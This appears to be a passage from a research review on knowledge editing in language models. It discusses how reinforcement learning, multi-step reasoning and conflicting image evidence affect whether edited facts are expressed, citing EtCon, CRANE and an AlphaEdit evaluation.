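Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EtCon*, argue that many edits store a fact that the model then fails to express in its own writing. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a series of new facts, it gave the new answer to 16.6% of the questions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to the same questions raised this to 62.9%. Without the edits, the same reinforcement learning raised success only from 2.8% to 5.2%.

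The comparison shows that the edits helped, but not that the facts were already fully stored. The training method generates several answers to a question and favours those with above-average rewards:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer *i* and *m* is the number of answers. If all the answers are wrong and earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. An edit that makes the right answer appear even occasionally could be enough for later training to reinforce it. In that case, the later training, rather than the edit, may have stored much of the fact.

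### Models that reason before answering

A model that reasons before answering has more chances to return to the old answer. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactual edits in Qwen3-32B. When the model answered immediately, AlphaEdit's edits worked on 97.6% of direct questions and 72.0% of paraphrases, but on only 17.6% of questions that used the edited fact as one step. Edits made with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did especially poorly on these multi-step questions when the model reasoned step by step. Those failures could come from the other steps, so paraphrases better test whether the edited fact itself carries over.

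Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, examined the reasoning of models that also process images. They put a new fact in the prompt that contradicted the picture, such as a different identity for a recognisable building. The model typically described the picture, noted the contradiction and rejected the new fact. With new photographs of the same subjects, Vision-R1 used the new fact correctly in 57.2% of cases when the picture was compatible with it and 10.8% when it was not. The failures with incompatible pictures were mostly due to the strength of the competing evidence. Fine-tuning instead stopped the model from producing its reasoning in a valid format at all.

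Reasoning may help with a real recall error, because it can recover the same answer the repair is meant to produce. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning alone removed more than half of the strongest models' recall failures. A repair that works well on immediate answers may therefore add little when the model reasons first, because reasoning already fixes many of the same errors.
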